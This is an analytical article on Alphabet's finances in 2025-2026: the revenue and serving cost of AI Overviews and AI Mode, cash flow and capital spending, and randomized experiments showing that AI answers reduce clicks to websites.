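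Google pays out part of the four cents it earns per search. In the second quarter of 2026, it paid 19.8% of its advertising revenue in traffic acquisition costs, which include payments to websites that show Google's ads. Alphabet attributes a recent fall in that share mainly to a shift in revenue from partner websites toward search, so the rate on search is probably below the average. That leaves Google with at least about 3.2 cents per search, which is the fairer number to compare with the cost of an AI answer. The upper limit of 0.59 cents for the cost of an AI Overview is nearly a fifth of that amount, compared with about a seventh of the full four cents.

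Revenue per search also varies widely around the average. On the October 2025 earnings call, Barclays analyst Ross Sandler said that about 20% of Google's queries were commercial. If all the revenue came from those queries, each would earn about 20 cents on average and the rest would earn nothing. The revenue Google loses when searches move to AI Mode therefore depends on whether those searches are commercial.

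### What Schindler said about AI Mode

TechSpot points out that Schindler did not disclose how much less an AI Mode query earns than an ordinary one. He also did not say how much of the slowdown this difference caused. Abu-Fadel reads Schindler's remark about lower monetization as identifying a contributing factor, not the sole cause, and the remark supports no stronger claim.

He also said that "the majority of AI Mode queries are incremental". This fits poorly with his explanation for the slowdown, because incremental queries cannot reduce revenue, however little they earn. If AI Mode did hold revenue back, the loss must have come from the minority of queries that, by his account, replaced ordinary searches.

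A minority can be enough. Take 100 AI Mode queries that earn one cent each, and suppose that the displaced ones among them would have earned four cents as ordinary searches. The 100 queries bring in $1.00. If 40 of them are displaced, Google gives up $1.60 of ordinary search revenue and ends up 60 cents worse off. If only 20 are displaced, it gives up 80 cents and comes out 20 cents ahead. Google breaks even when

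share of queries displaced = revenue per AI Mode query ÷ revenue per ordinary query it replaces

With one cent and four cents, that share is 25%, so "the majority" would have to mean more than 75% for AI Mode to add to revenue. If an AI Mode query earned half as much as the search it replaced, a bare majority would be enough. Schindler gave neither the exact share nor the size of the gap in revenue per query, so his statement doesn't establish whether AI Mode helps or hurts revenue.

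He may instead have meant that revenue no longer keeps pace with queries. Analysts who hear about record query growth expect record revenue growth, and he may have been explaining why it hadn't come. If so, AI Mode "weighed on" growth only in comparison with what the same number of ordinary queries would have earned, and Google may have lost nothing.

If revenue had grown 17% again in the third quarter instead of slowing, Google would have taken in about $2.8 billion more. For displacement to explain that shortfall at four cents a search, roughly 70 billion searches would have had to move to AI Mode in three months and earn nothing there. AI Mode had passed a billion monthly users by July, so this comes to around 23 displaced searches per user per month. Schindler says most AI Mode queries are incremental, so each user would have had to make more than 46 queries a month in total. That seems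 like a lot, because the user count includes everyone who opened the feature even once.

If the displaced searches were all commercial ones worth 20 cents each, however, 14 billion would be enough, or fewer than five per user per month. In both cases, these would have to be in addition to any searches AI Mode had already displaced by the spring, when revenue was growing 17%. AI Mode probably did not cause the whole slowdown, given the harder comparison with 2025, but it could account for a good part of it if the people switching to AI Mode include shoppers.

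Schindler's description of many AI Mode queries as "upper funnel" leaves open whether AI Mode raises or lowers search revenue. If AI Mode mostly attracts people at an early stage of choosing a product, it takes few of the searches that earn the most. Some of those people may later make an ordinary search and click on an ad. Google would then count the money under ordinary search, and AI Mode's own figures would understate its contribution. But AI Mode can also help a shopper reach a decision, so that they never make the valuable search at the end of the process. Google presumably has the data to tell which is more common, because it could switch AI Mode off for a random group of users and compare their spending with that of other users. Schindler did not cite such a test.

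### The 2025 claim about AI Overviews

On the October 2025 call, Schindler told investors that Google saw AI Overviews earning "at approximately the same rate", which seems to conflict with his remarks about lower monetization a year later. He said this held with the ads Google was already showing around and inside the AI response, and called it a baseline for further innovation.

The two statements are consistent because they concern different products, and only AI Mode replaces the ordinary results page and its ads. Schindler distinguished between the products on the same 2025 call, saying that Google was only testing ads in AI Mode and that it was too early to give details. AI Mode had 75 million daily users then, too few to make much difference to a business of this size.

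Both statements can be true even if the average search earns less. Suppose a page with an AI Overview earns four cents, the same as an ordinary results page, and an AI Mode query earns one cent. If AI Mode handles 10% of queries, the average is 3.7 cents. If it handles 30%, the average falls to 3.1 cents, even though each product earns as much per query as before. Google has joined the two into one search experience, which makes such a shift more likely because AI Mode is now one tap away from the overview.

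The 2025 claim is also imprecise, because Schindler did not say what he was comparing AI Overviews with. He may have meant that queries with an overview earn as much as the same queries would earn without one. That would be strong evidence against the idea that overviews drive away ad clicks, though Google would need a controlled experiment to establish it. He may instead have meant that queries with an overview earn about as much as the average search. In that case, overviews could reduce revenue on every query where they appear, and the loss would be hidden if Google showed them on queries that would otherwise earn more than average.

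On the call, Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan asked Schindler what happens to clicks per query and to prices in the new formats. Schindler answered that monetization was about the same for AI results as for ordinary ones, and gave overall figures for paid clicks and cost-per-click, which don't separate the two. Mark Shmulik of Bernstein then asked how the economics of more queries compared with the added cost of delivering AI answers. Schindler repeated that monetization was about the same and didn't address the cost.

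That omission matters because a higher serving cost would lower the profit on each query even if Schindler is exactly right that AI Overviews do not change revenue per query. At the ceiling of 0.59 cents, the reduction would be modest, and extra queries could make up for it.

Google executives told investors in 2025 that AI features were increasing both total and commercial queries and so creating more opportunities to earn money. This broader argument has held up less well. For several quarters the results were consistent with it, as revenue growth rose from 15% to 19%. Then in the third quarter of 2026, query growth reached a five-year high and revenue growth fell to 12%. One quarter measured against a strong quarter a year earlier doesn't refute the argument, but it does show that more queries no longer reliably mean faster revenue growth, at least while Google shows few ads in AI Mode.

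### Why Search fell below half of revenue

"Search and other" made up 49.7% of Alphabet's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, down from 55% a year earlier. The share was still 55% in the first quarter of 2026, then fell to 53% in the second. Alongside headlines about AI hurting Google's business, the falling share can look like a fall in search revenue.

Search revenue grew by $6.8 billion over the year. Google Cloud's revenue grew by $15.6 billion, from $15.16 billion to $30.71 billion, and accounted for more than 60% of Alphabet's total growth. If Cloud's revenue had stayed flat and nothing else had changed, Search's share of Alphabet's revenue would have risen to about 57%.

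Since the second quarter of 2026, Cloud revenue has also included sales of systems built on Alphabet's TPU chips. These hardware sales to other companies reduce Search's share of Alphabet's total revenue, but they are unrelated to how people search.

The combined share of Alphabet's revenue from ads on search, YouTube and partner websites fell from 72% to about 64% over the same year, according to Abu-Fadel. Revenue from all three still grew, with YouTube's ad revenue rising from $10.26 billion to $11.2 billion and revenue from partner sites rising by 1.4%.

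## What Alphabet's accounts show about spending and cash

Alphabet's operating income, which is its revenue minus the cost of running its businesses, rose 30% to $40.58 billion in the third quarter of 2026. In the same quarter, net income fell 24% to $26.47 billion and cash from operations fell 13% to $42.3 billion.

Net income fell because of Alphabet's shares in other companies, not because of search. Accounting rules require Alphabet to include changes in the value of these shares in net income even if it sells none of them. Xinhua reports that it recorded a loss of $8.66 billion on the holdings, compared with a gain of $10.73 billion a year earlier. That swing of $19.4 billion was about twice the $9.3 billion increase in operating income. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) quotes the analyst Luke Lango, who called the loss "accounting noise" and traced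 it to Alphabet's stake in the rocket company SpaceX.

The same accounting had raised the previous quarter's net income far more. In the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet reported net income of $112.2 billion on operating income of $40.8 billion. Gains on its shareholdings made up most of the difference. Search profits neither tripled that quarter nor collapsed in the autumn.

The 30% rise in operating income is also misleading, because a $3.5 billion charge for a European Commission fine lowered operating income in the comparison quarter, the third quarter of 2025 (Alphabet, 2025). Without that charge, operating income would have grown about 17%. Also excluding a $1.0 billion charge for two newer European fines in 2026 raises the growth to about 20%, still less than the 25% growth in revenue.

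### The cash shortfall

The $9.1 billion shortfall in the third quarter of 2026 was the second in a row.

| Quarter | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $48.4 billion | $24.0 billion | $24.5 billion |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $52.4 billion | $27.9 billion | $24.6 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | about $46 billion | $35.7 billion | about $10 billion |
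| Second quarter of 2026 | about $39 billion | $44.9 billion | −$5.9 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |

Alphabet's free cash flow was still positive over the twelve months to September 2026, at $19.7 billion, but it was 73% lower than in the previous twelve months, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Cash from operations grew over those twelve months, so higher spending caused the whole drop. In the third quarter alone, however, cash from operations fell, even though the businesses were more profitable.

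The reason is working capital, the money tied up in day-to-day business, such as unpaid customer bills and unsold goods. Changes in working capital used $17.4 billion of cash in the quarter, whereas a year earlier they had added $3.8 billion. Customers owed Alphabet $3.9 billion more at the end of the quarter than at the start, and its inventory grew by $3.2 billion. Inventory had been rising all year, from $2.4 billion in December 2025 to $13.3 billion in September. The new sales of TPU systems probably explain much of the increase, though Rijo notes that Alphabet doesn't give a reason in its earnings release.

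A one-off payment also reduced cash. According to Rijo, Alphabet paid $5.2 billion to settle a European fine over Android, its phone software, which the European Commission had first imposed in 2018. US accounting rules classify fines paid to governments as operating cash flows, so the payment should be included in the $42.3 billion. Without it, free cash flow for the quarter becomes:

$47.5 billion − $51.4 billion = −$3.9 billion

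The fine therefore accounts for more than half of the shortfall. Without it, cash from operations would have fallen about 2% from a year earlier instead of 13%. Cash flow in the year-earlier quarter, the third quarter of 2025, was also strong because a change in US tax law let Alphabet deduct research and equipment costs sooner.

Even without the fine, Alphabet spends more cash than its business brings in, and cash flow was negative in the second quarter, which included no such payment. But excluding the fine changes the trend, with the shortfall shrinking from $5.9 billion to $3.9 billion between the two quarters. Alphabet's spending plan will probably reverse that improvement before the end of the year.

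### Spending plans and how Alphabet pays for them

Alphabet spent $91.4 billion on long-lived assets in 2025 and began 2026 planning to spend $175 billion to $185 billion. It raised that range to between $180 billion and $190 billion in the spring (S&P Global, 2026) and raised it again in July (Kataria, 2026, *Alphabet postQ*). The range is now $195 billion to $205 billion, which Alphabet confirmed in October.

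Alphabet had spent $132 billion by the end of September, so its plan requires another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter. If operations bring in between $42 billion and $52 billion, as they did in the third quarter and in the last quarter of 2025, free cash flow will be between minus $11 billion and minus $31 billion, a larger shortfall than the one reported in October's headlines.

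Gerut gives an expected figure of about $300 billion for 2027. Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, put off the details until the fourth-quarter results, so the figure is better treated as a forecast than a firm plan.

To help pay for all this, Alphabet has sold shares. In June it announced that it had raised $84.8 billion this way, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway, the investment company. Alphabet's accounts show $49.6 billion from share sales by the end of that month. About $19 billion of this came from preferred shares, which pay a dividend of 6.25% a year and later convert into ordinary shares. Share sales in the third quarter brought in another $12.4 billion. Alphabet has also stopped buying back its own shares, on which it spent $28.3 billion in the first half of 2025.

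Alphabet has also borrowed heavily. Its long-term debt rose from $46.5 billion in December 2025 to $98.2 billion in June 2026, and one of its bonds does not fall due until 2126. It sold another $28.7 billion of notes in the third quarter, which would bring long-term debt to about $127 billion if it repaid none of the older debt. At an assumed rate of 5%, interest on that debt would be about $6 billion a year. Alphabet can easily afford this, because its operating income is more than $40 billion a quarter.

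The share and note sales in the third quarter raised $41.1 billion, more than four times the shortfall. Alphabet raised more than the shortfall partly because free cash flow leaves out some large uses of cash. In the first half of 2026, when free cash flow was still about $4 billion, the company spent $33.7 billion on acquisitions and intangible assets such as patents, and another $22.1 billion on securities that do not trade on a public market. It also built up its reserves to $242.5 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of June, nearly twice as much as in December.

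Alphabet is therefore not about to run out of money, but existing shareholders now own a smaller part of the company and no longer receive cash through buybacks. They will gain overall only if the new data centers earn enough to make up for both losses.

### Purchase commitments

Alphabet's quarterly filing lists $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, which are sometimes mistaken for debt. A commitment stays off the balance sheet until the other side delivers, according to *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026). For example, someone who orders a $30,000 car for delivery next year has a commitment, which becomes a debt if they take the car home on credit.

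*Alphabet's purchase commitments surge past US$800 billion amid AI infrastructure expansion* (Chang, 2026) puts the total at $811 billion at the end of June, $113 billion more than three months earlier. The contracts cover chips, servers and electricity, but also video rights, and some run past 2031. Adding the commitments to the spending plans would count much of the same money twice, because an order for servers becomes capital expenditure when Alphabet receives and pays for them. Sean warns that the big technology companies count commitments differently, so comparisons between them are unreliable.

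The $924.4 billion excludes $130.5 billion of data center and energy leases that Alphabet has signed but that have not started yet. It also excludes $98.5 billion of guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment. Alphabet will have to pay under these guarantees only if someone else fails to.

Commitments make it harder for Alphabet to cut back. A company that has bought too many servers can stop ordering more, but it still has to take those it has already ordered or pay to get out of the contract. If demand for AI disappointed in 2027, Alphabet's spending would probably fall more slowly than its income.

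### How servers become depreciation

Quarterly capital expenditure more than doubled over the year, rising by $27.4 billion, but quarterly depreciation rose by only $2.8 billion, from $5.6 billion to $8.4 billion. Most of the cost of the new equipment has yet to reduce Alphabet's profits.

In October 2025 Ashkenazi told investors that about 60% of Alphabet's investment in technical infrastructure was going into servers and 40% into data centers and networking equipment. If the same split applies to $200 billion of spending in 2026, Alphabet will buy $120 billion of servers. Depreciation over six years would be $20 billion a year. If Alphabet puts the servers into use evenly over 2026, only half of that amount, $10 billion, would fall in that year. The table adds the servers that Alphabet would buy in 2027 if it spent $300 billion with the same split.

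| Depreciation in | Servers bought in 2026 | Servers bought in 2027 | Both years' servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $10 billion | – | $10 billion |
| 2027 | $20 billion | $15 billion | $35 billion |
| 2028 | $20 billion | $30 billion | $50 billion |

Between 2026 and 2028, the yearly charge for these servers rises by $40 billion. That is about a quarter of Alphabet's current operating income of about $160 billion a year. The example leaves out buildings and networking equipment. It also leaves out older servers whose depreciation will end in the meantime, but Alphabet spent much less on those.

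The six-year lifetime is an estimate. Until 2023 Alphabet assumed that servers lasted four years. On that assumption, the $120 billion of servers would cost $30 billion a year for four years. If newer chips make today's servers obsolete sooner than Alphabet expects, its current profits are overstated.

The extra depreciation lowers Alphabet's profit unless the servers earn enough to cover it. Cloud customers pay Alphabet directly to rent servers. A server that answers search queries justifies its cost only if people make more searches that show ads, or if it keeps them from switching to a competitor.

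### How much of the spending is for search

Alphabet does not report capital expenditure by segment, so outsiders have to estimate how much of it is for search. Knowing that 60% goes into servers doesn't help much, because the same kinds of chips can train a model, answer a search query or run a cloud customer's software.

Management did, though, say how it prioritizes computing when asked on the July earnings call. According to Statementdog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of the call with a Chinese summary, work on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most mental tasks, comes first. Search, YouTube and Cloud share what is left. This order shows that a good deal of the computing goes to developing models that can't be attributed to any single product, but it doesn't give the share each use receives.

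The evidence is better for Cloud, because customers have signed contracts. Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information* defines the company's revenue backlog as commitments in customer contracts, mainly for Google Cloud, that it has not yet booked as revenue. Alphabet told investors in April that the backlog had nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 to more than $460 billion. By the end of September it had reached $567.7 billion. This is more than four and a half years of Cloud revenue at the current rate, so Alphabet needs a lot of new capacity just to deliver what it has already sold.

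Alphabet is so short of computing capacity that it rents some from other companies. On the July call, management said it would use suppliers such as SpaceX to serve large customers, despite the high short-term cost. Alphabet would have little reason to do this if it were building data centers mainly to answer search queries.

Alphabet will collect the full backlog only if its customers remain able to pay. Rijo points out that $16.8 billion of the backlog comes from Crux AI, a joint venture that Google partly owns. The backlog is also well below Alphabet's purchase commitments, so signed Cloud contracts can't justify all of the planned spending. Future Cloud sales, model development and Google's own products have to justify the rest.

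A rough calculation shows how much the answer depends on the division of spending. Suppose Cloud accounted for half of the third quarter's capital expenditure. Without Cloud, Alphabet would have spent $25.7 billion less. But it would also have lost about $15.3 billion of cash from Cloud's operations, which is Cloud's operating income of $11.1 billion plus about $4.2 billion of depreciation, an expense that uses no cash. Ignoring taxes and working capital, Alphabet's free cash flow would have been $10.4 billion higher, at $1.3 billion. If Cloud accounted for only a third of the spending and depreciation, free cash flow without it would have been about minus $5.9 billion.

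Cloud's growth could therefore plausibly explain the whole shortfall, but only if Cloud receives close to half of the investment. Even if its share is smaller, the rest also covers YouTube and model development, so it is not all for search.

The cost of a single answer gives another way to estimate search's share. Putting an AI answer on all 5 trillion searches a year would cost $3.5 billion at the earlier estimate of 0.07 cents for a median Gemini prompt. If all of that were depreciation on servers lasting six years, the servers would have cost $21 billion, or about a tenth of the 2026 spending plan. At the ceiling of 0.59 cents for an AI Overview, they would have cost $177 billion, nearly as much as the whole plan.

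The true figure probably lies between the two, since developer prices are likely to overstate Google's costs and the median prompt is likely to understate the cost of a search answer. Both figures cover the whole stock of servers, which Google would build up over several years. Search could be a small or substantial part of the spending, but it is unlikely to be the main part unless its costs are close to the ceiling.

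### What the segment profits show

If AI answers were very expensive to provide, computing costs in Google Services, the segment that contains Search, would grow faster than revenue. The segment's operating margin, the share of revenue left as operating profit, would then fall. Comparing the third quarters of different years avoids most seasonal differences, such as the extra advertising before Christmas.

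| Third quarter of | Services revenue | Services operating profit | Services margin | Cloud margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $76.5 billion | $30.9 billion | 40.3% | 17.1% |
| 2025 | $87.1 billion | $33.5 billion | 38.5% | 23.7% |
| 2025, without the $3.5 billion fine | $87.1 billion | $37.0 billion | 42.5% | 23.7% |
| 2026 | $96.3 billion | $39.2 billion | 40.7% | 36.2% |

The comparison with 2024 is the most useful because AI Overviews had reached only a few countries by that summer and AI Mode did not yet exist. Over the next two years, Google showed AI answers to billions of people, and the Services margin barely changed. Operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was 27% higher than in the same quarter of 2024.

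If AI answers had added costs of $30 billion a year, the figure for an AI Overview on every search at the ceiling price, they would have taken about eight percentage points off the Services margin. Other savings could have offset some of that, but a drop that large would be hard to miss. No such drop has appeared, and one likely reason is the falling cost of each answer.

The comparison with 2025 is less favorable to Google. The reported margin rose from 38.5% to 40.7%, but only because the fine had lowered the 2025 figure. Excluding that fine, the margin fell by almost two points. Alphabet may have charged the $1.0 billion for the newer European fines to Services, as it did with the 2025 fine. If so, the underlying margin in 2026 was about 41.7%, and the fall was 0.8 points, or about $800 million a quarter on revenue of $96.3 billion.

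The Services margin had also been higher in the first quarter of 2026, at about 45%. The drop since then amounts to $3 billion or $4 billion a quarter, depending on how one treats the newer fines. Search growth slowed over the same period, which by itself lowers the margin when costs keep rising as planned.

A modest cost from AI search could explain the underlying fall in the Services margin, but so could several other things. Alphabet's quarterly depreciation rose by $2.8 billion over the year. If half of that increase fell on Services, it would have lowered the margin by 1.4 points, more than the underlying fall, and some of that depreciation belongs to YouTube and other products. The segment also includes phones and subscriptions, whose costs vary from quarter to quarter. Other changes raise the margin and could hide an increase in computing costs. For example, Google now pays its partners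 a smaller share of advertising revenue.

Cloud's margin rose much faster than that of Services, even though Cloud is adding servers quickly. S&P Global puts Cloud's margin at 32.9% in the first quarter of 2026, and it had reached 36.2% by the third. Cloud provided $7.5 billion of the $9.3 billion increase in Alphabet's operating income over the year. This may not last, because management expects TPU system sales to grow sharply in 2027 and put pressure on Cloud's margin.

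Some of the cost of AI appears in neither the Services segment nor the Cloud segment. Together the two earned $50.3 billion of operating profit in the third quarter of 2026, but Alphabet as a whole earned $40.6 billion. The $9.7 billion difference consists of losses at smaller businesses, such as the driverless-car company Waymo, and "Alphabet-level activities", which include much of the cost of developing general AI models. A year earlier the difference was $5.9 billion.

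If Alphabet had charged the whole $3.8 billion increase to Services, the Services margin in the third quarter of 2026 would have been 36.7% instead of 40.7%. That would charge Services too much, since Cloud customers and the Gemini app use the same models, and Waymo's losses have nothing to do with search. But some of the money pays for models that write search answers, so the costs reported for Services leave out part of what AI search costs Alphabet. This spending doesn't affect whether a single AI answer makes a profit, because the serving cost excludes training, but it does affect whether all the answers together earn enough to pay for the models.

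## What experiments and usage data show about clicks and ads

Alphabet's accounts don't separate ad clicks on pages with an AI answer from other ad clicks. The most reliable way to measure how AI answers affect clicks is to show them to a random subset of users and compare what the two groups click on. In 2026 outside researchers did this by changing the search page in volunteers' browsers.

### Hiding AI Overviews

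For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All used Google as their main search engine and browsed with Chrome on a desktop computer. Each installed a browser extension that recorded their browsing and could alter a page before they saw it.

The extension randomly assigned people to three groups. It left Google unchanged for 396 people. For another 374, it hid every AI Overview and moved the remaining results up to fill the gap. It sent every search by the other 295 to AI Mode. The researchers observed each person for up to two weeks in January and February 2026. More than 95% of the people in the unchanged and hidden-overview groups noticed no change or weren't sure, so they had little reason to behave differently because of the experiment.

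About 42% of searches triggered an overview, which the extension then either left in place or hid. The results for those searches were:

| Per search that triggered an overview | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on unpaid links to websites | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks to other Google pages, such as images | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Clicks on ads | 0.02 | 0.02 |

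Overviews therefore reduced clicks on unpaid links by about 38%. The figure is 39.8% in a June revision of the paper, according to PPC Land. The two groups behaved almost identically on searches that triggered no overview, where the extension changed nothing.

Nearly all of the loss came from overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. Hiding one of those raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search, while hiding one further down made no measurable difference. Google chose the positions, though, so the two groups of searches may have differed in other ways. Clicks on links inside overviews offset little of the loss. In a ProMarket article, Agarwal and Sen put them at about 8% of all clicks.

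People who saw overviews made 98 searches each over the two weeks, and people who didn't made about five fewer. The margin of error on that difference runs from about 22 fewer searches to 12 more, so it could easily be due to chance. Google said in May 2025 that overviews had increased usage by more than 10% for the kinds of queries that show them, in large markets such as the United States and India. That would amount to about four extra searches per person in this experiment, which is too small to confirm or rule out such an effect.

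The two groups also rated Google equally, at about 4 out of 5 for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. Google pays to compute an answer for two searches in five, yet the answers didn't raise these users' ratings. Overviews may still be worth the money if they stop people from gradually moving to a chatbot such as ChatGPT, but a two-week experiment is too short to show that.

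Ad clicks matter most for Google's revenue, but Agarwal and Sen acknowledge that they measured these less precisely. At 0.02 ad clicks per search, the 29,423 searches that triggered an overview produced roughly 600 ad clicks, or about 300 in each group. Even if every click were independent, chance could make two such groups differ by about 16%. The true margin is wider because some people click on many ads and others on none.

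A little under 25% of all ad clicks in the unchanged group came from searches with an overview, so a 16% change in those clicks would change the total by 3% or 4%. On Google's quarterly search revenue of $63 billion, that would be more than $2 billion. The experiment makes a collapse in ad clicks very unlikely, but overviews could still be costing or earning Google that much each quarter.

The sample also includes few of the searches that earn the most money. In the revised paper, as PPC Land describes it, 71% of searches were informational (the person wanted to learn something), and overviews clearly reduced clicks on these. Only 12% were transactional (the person wanted to buy or book something), and for these the effect on unpaid clicks was indistinguishable from zero. Results could also differ on phones, where an overview fills more of the screen and pushes whatever is below it further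 down.

### Why website clicks and ad clicks can move apart

Google earns nothing when someone clicks an unpaid link, so it loses no revenue if an AI overview explains how often to replace running shoes, even though the website that would have explained it loses a visitor. Someone who wants to buy the shoes still has to go to a shop, and may click an ad to get there.

Page layout also affects ad clicks. According to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), overviews appear above all other results and, in some layouts, above or beside the ads. When the ads come first, an overview pushes down only the unpaid links, which might increase ad clicks. When the overview comes first, people may read it and leave before they reach an ad. If ad clicks fall in one layout and rise in another, an average across all pages can hide the loss.

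Wikipedia is the clearest example of a traffic loss that costs Google nothing directly, because Wikipedia carries no ads and Google never earned anything from the visits themselves. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used Google's release of overviews in the United States as a natural experiment, comparing traffic to English articles with traffic to the same articles in other languages, whose readers were mostly unaffected at first. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* puts the resulting loss at about 15%. The effect on searches that showed an overview must have been larger, because many readers of English Wikipedia live outside the United States and many searches triggered no overview.

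Other lost visits do cost Google money, because many publishers let Google place ads on their pages and split the revenue with it. Alphabet reports this income as Google Network, separately from "Search and other". It came to $7.45 billion in the third quarter of 2026, less than an eighth of search revenue, according to Abu-Fadel.

### Sending every search to AI Mode

Stephanie Wang and colleagues published a second experiment, with 1,100 people, in August 2026 as *AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals Without Improving User Experience*. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to report only the striking results. Lazuk (2026), in *Examining New Research, "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals"*, summarizes the findings for search marketers. One group used Google without AI Overviews or AI Mode, and another used only AI Mode. Dobler (2026), in *Studie*, reports that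 the AI Mode period lasted one week.

This is probably the study of over 1,000 users that Montti (2026) reported in *Research Shows Google AI Mode Sends Less Clicks*, published by Search Engine Journal in September. Agarwal and Sen's experiment also had over 1,000 users, and its results also suggest that AI Mode reduces clicks. The table compares the experiments' effects on the share of searches that led to a click on a website.

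| | AI features removed | AI Mode only |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | +8.8 points | −18.8 points |
| Agarwal and Sen | +10 points | −10 points |

The results for removing AI are close, even though Agarwal and Sen hid only the overviews. The gap for AI Mode is larger, and two features of their experiment may explain it. They counted a whole conversation as one search, so five questions followed by a single click counted as a search that led to a website. Many people also left the AI Mode group, either by removing the extension or by installing a different one to get around it. Those who stayed probably liked AI Mode better than those who left did, so Agarwal and Sen treat this part as exploratory.

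Even the people who stayed rated their satisfaction with Google at about 2.9 out of 5, compared with 4 in the other groups. Wang and colleagues likewise found that AI Mode reduced trust, satisfaction and people's sense of control. Participants complained that it was hard to reach particular websites. Part of the dissatisfaction must come from forcing people to use AI Mode for everything, even to reach their bank's home page.

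People who search without clicking may have found the answer on the results page, which researchers call "good abandonment". *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) describes a way to distinguish this from giving up. Human reviewers judge complete search sessions, and software trained on their judgments scores new ones. Twelve randomized experiments gave initial evidence that the scores point in the right direction. Click counts alone can't show whether AI Mode satisfied people, but the low ratings in both experiments suggest that many of the missing clicks were not good abandonment.

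Lazuk reports that AI Mode increased the use of competing search engines (Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo) by 11.2 percentage points, which is the more worrying result for Google. Google loses all the ad revenue from a search that moves to Bing, and comparisons of revenue per query on Google would not include this loss. The experiment probably exaggerates the danger, because in ordinary life someone who dislikes an AI Mode answer can go back to Google's usual results, which is easier than switching to another company.

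The same experiment offers some evidence on Schindler's claim that most AI Mode queries are incremental. People limited to AI Mode apparently didn't search more. They had fewer, longer search sessions, and they didn't make more searches per session or phrase more queries as questions. But this evidence is weak, because Schindler was talking about people who can use AI Mode in addition to ordinary search, and the experiment took ordinary search away.

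AI search can also increase use of a search engine. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) reports that the Chinese search company Baidu tested its AI search system on 1% of its traffic. Compared with the old system, page views rose by 1.04% and daily users by 1.85%, and people reworded their queries 1.45% less often. These changes are small but statistically significant, though Baidu was testing its own product. A 1% increase in page views would not make up for AI answers that earned much less than the pages they replaced.

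### Google's own ad tests

Google began placing ads inside AI Overviews for phone users in the United States in October 2024, and extended them to desktop users there in May 2025. It takes text and shopping ads from advertisers' existing campaigns and chooses them to fit the answer as well as the question. If someone asks why their knees hurt after running and the overview mentions worn-out shoes, Google can show an ad for new ones, even though a shoe shop wouldn't normally bid on that question. Google could therefore earn money from queries that used to carry no ads.

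In May 2025, Google announced its tests of ads in AI Mode. In January 2026, it added a pilot called Direct Offers, which lets retailers offer a discount to people who seem ready to buy. Abu-Fadel reports that Google is expanding AI Mode ads worldwide and, in the United States, introducing "multi-turn ads," which can appear later in a conversation. A person might begin by asking for a marathon training plan and mention shoes only in the fourth question, so an ad system that used only the opening question would miss the best moment to advertise them.

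Many such conversations happen well before a purchase. *Paid Search Is Moving Up The Funnel* (Jarboe, 2026) suggests ways for advertisers to test whether reaching people this early pays off. Google also needs to know, because advertisers won't keep paying for clicks that lead to few sales.

Google has not published results from its ad tests that would let outsiders check whether monetization on overviews is as "encouraging" as Schindler says. Outsiders would need to know how many AI answers carry an ad, how often people click on it, and how much advertisers pay per click. When Google expanded ads in overviews in 2025, it gave advertisers no separate report on clicks from them, so advertisers could not work out what those clicks were worth.

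A successful ad test may also leave out the comparison investors care about, which is between AI Mode and ordinary search. Suppose Google tries two ad formats in AI Mode, and one earns 1.5 cents per query while the other earns 1 cent. The better format earns 50% more than the other, but still much less than the four cents an average search earns.

The most useful comparison would be total ad revenue per person with and without AI answers, and Google has very probably made it. In *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, an episode of the Mobile Dev Memo podcast, the researchers who ran the hidden-overview experiment said that Google "must have done that internally", on millions of users. Reducing the 16% margin on ad clicks to 5% would take about 300,000 searches with an overview, even assuming that clicks are independent. At 5 trillion searches a year, Google handles that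 many searches with an overview in about five seconds. It presumably knows how overviews affect ad revenue and has chosen not to publish the figure.

### What browsing panels measured

Before the experiments, most evidence came from observing how people used search pages with and without an overview. The best-known figures come from the Pew Research Center, a nonprofit that sells nothing to websites or advertisers. Pew tracked almost 70,000 Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025, according to the UCLA Anderson Review. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one.

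*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports matching figures from a panel of the same size. About 18% of searches produced an overview, and people very rarely clicked on the sources it cited. The gap in clicks remained after the researchers controlled for differences in the queries, but they note that observational data can't establish the cause. They sorted behavior into five categories by the next page a person visited. None of the categories was for ads, so the study doesn't measure paid clicks.

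Google dismissed Pew's work as relying on "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", PPC Land reports, but the later experiment supports Pew's finding that people click less when a summary appears. Pew's figures imply that people were 47% less likely to click when they saw one. In the experiment, 28% of searches with an overview led to a website, compared with 46% when the extension hid the overview, a fall of 39%. The click rates differ between the two studies, partly because Pew counted only the next page visited, but the relative falls are similar.

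Companies that sell services to website owners have published larger numbers. SparkToro, which sells audience-research software, found that 68% of the searches it examined from January to April 2026 ended without a click, even though it counted clicks on ads and on Google services such as Maps, according to Tech Newsday's *Google searches without clicks reach 68% as AI features expand*. When an overview appeared, click-through rates (the share of people shown a page or link who click) were nearly 60% lower.

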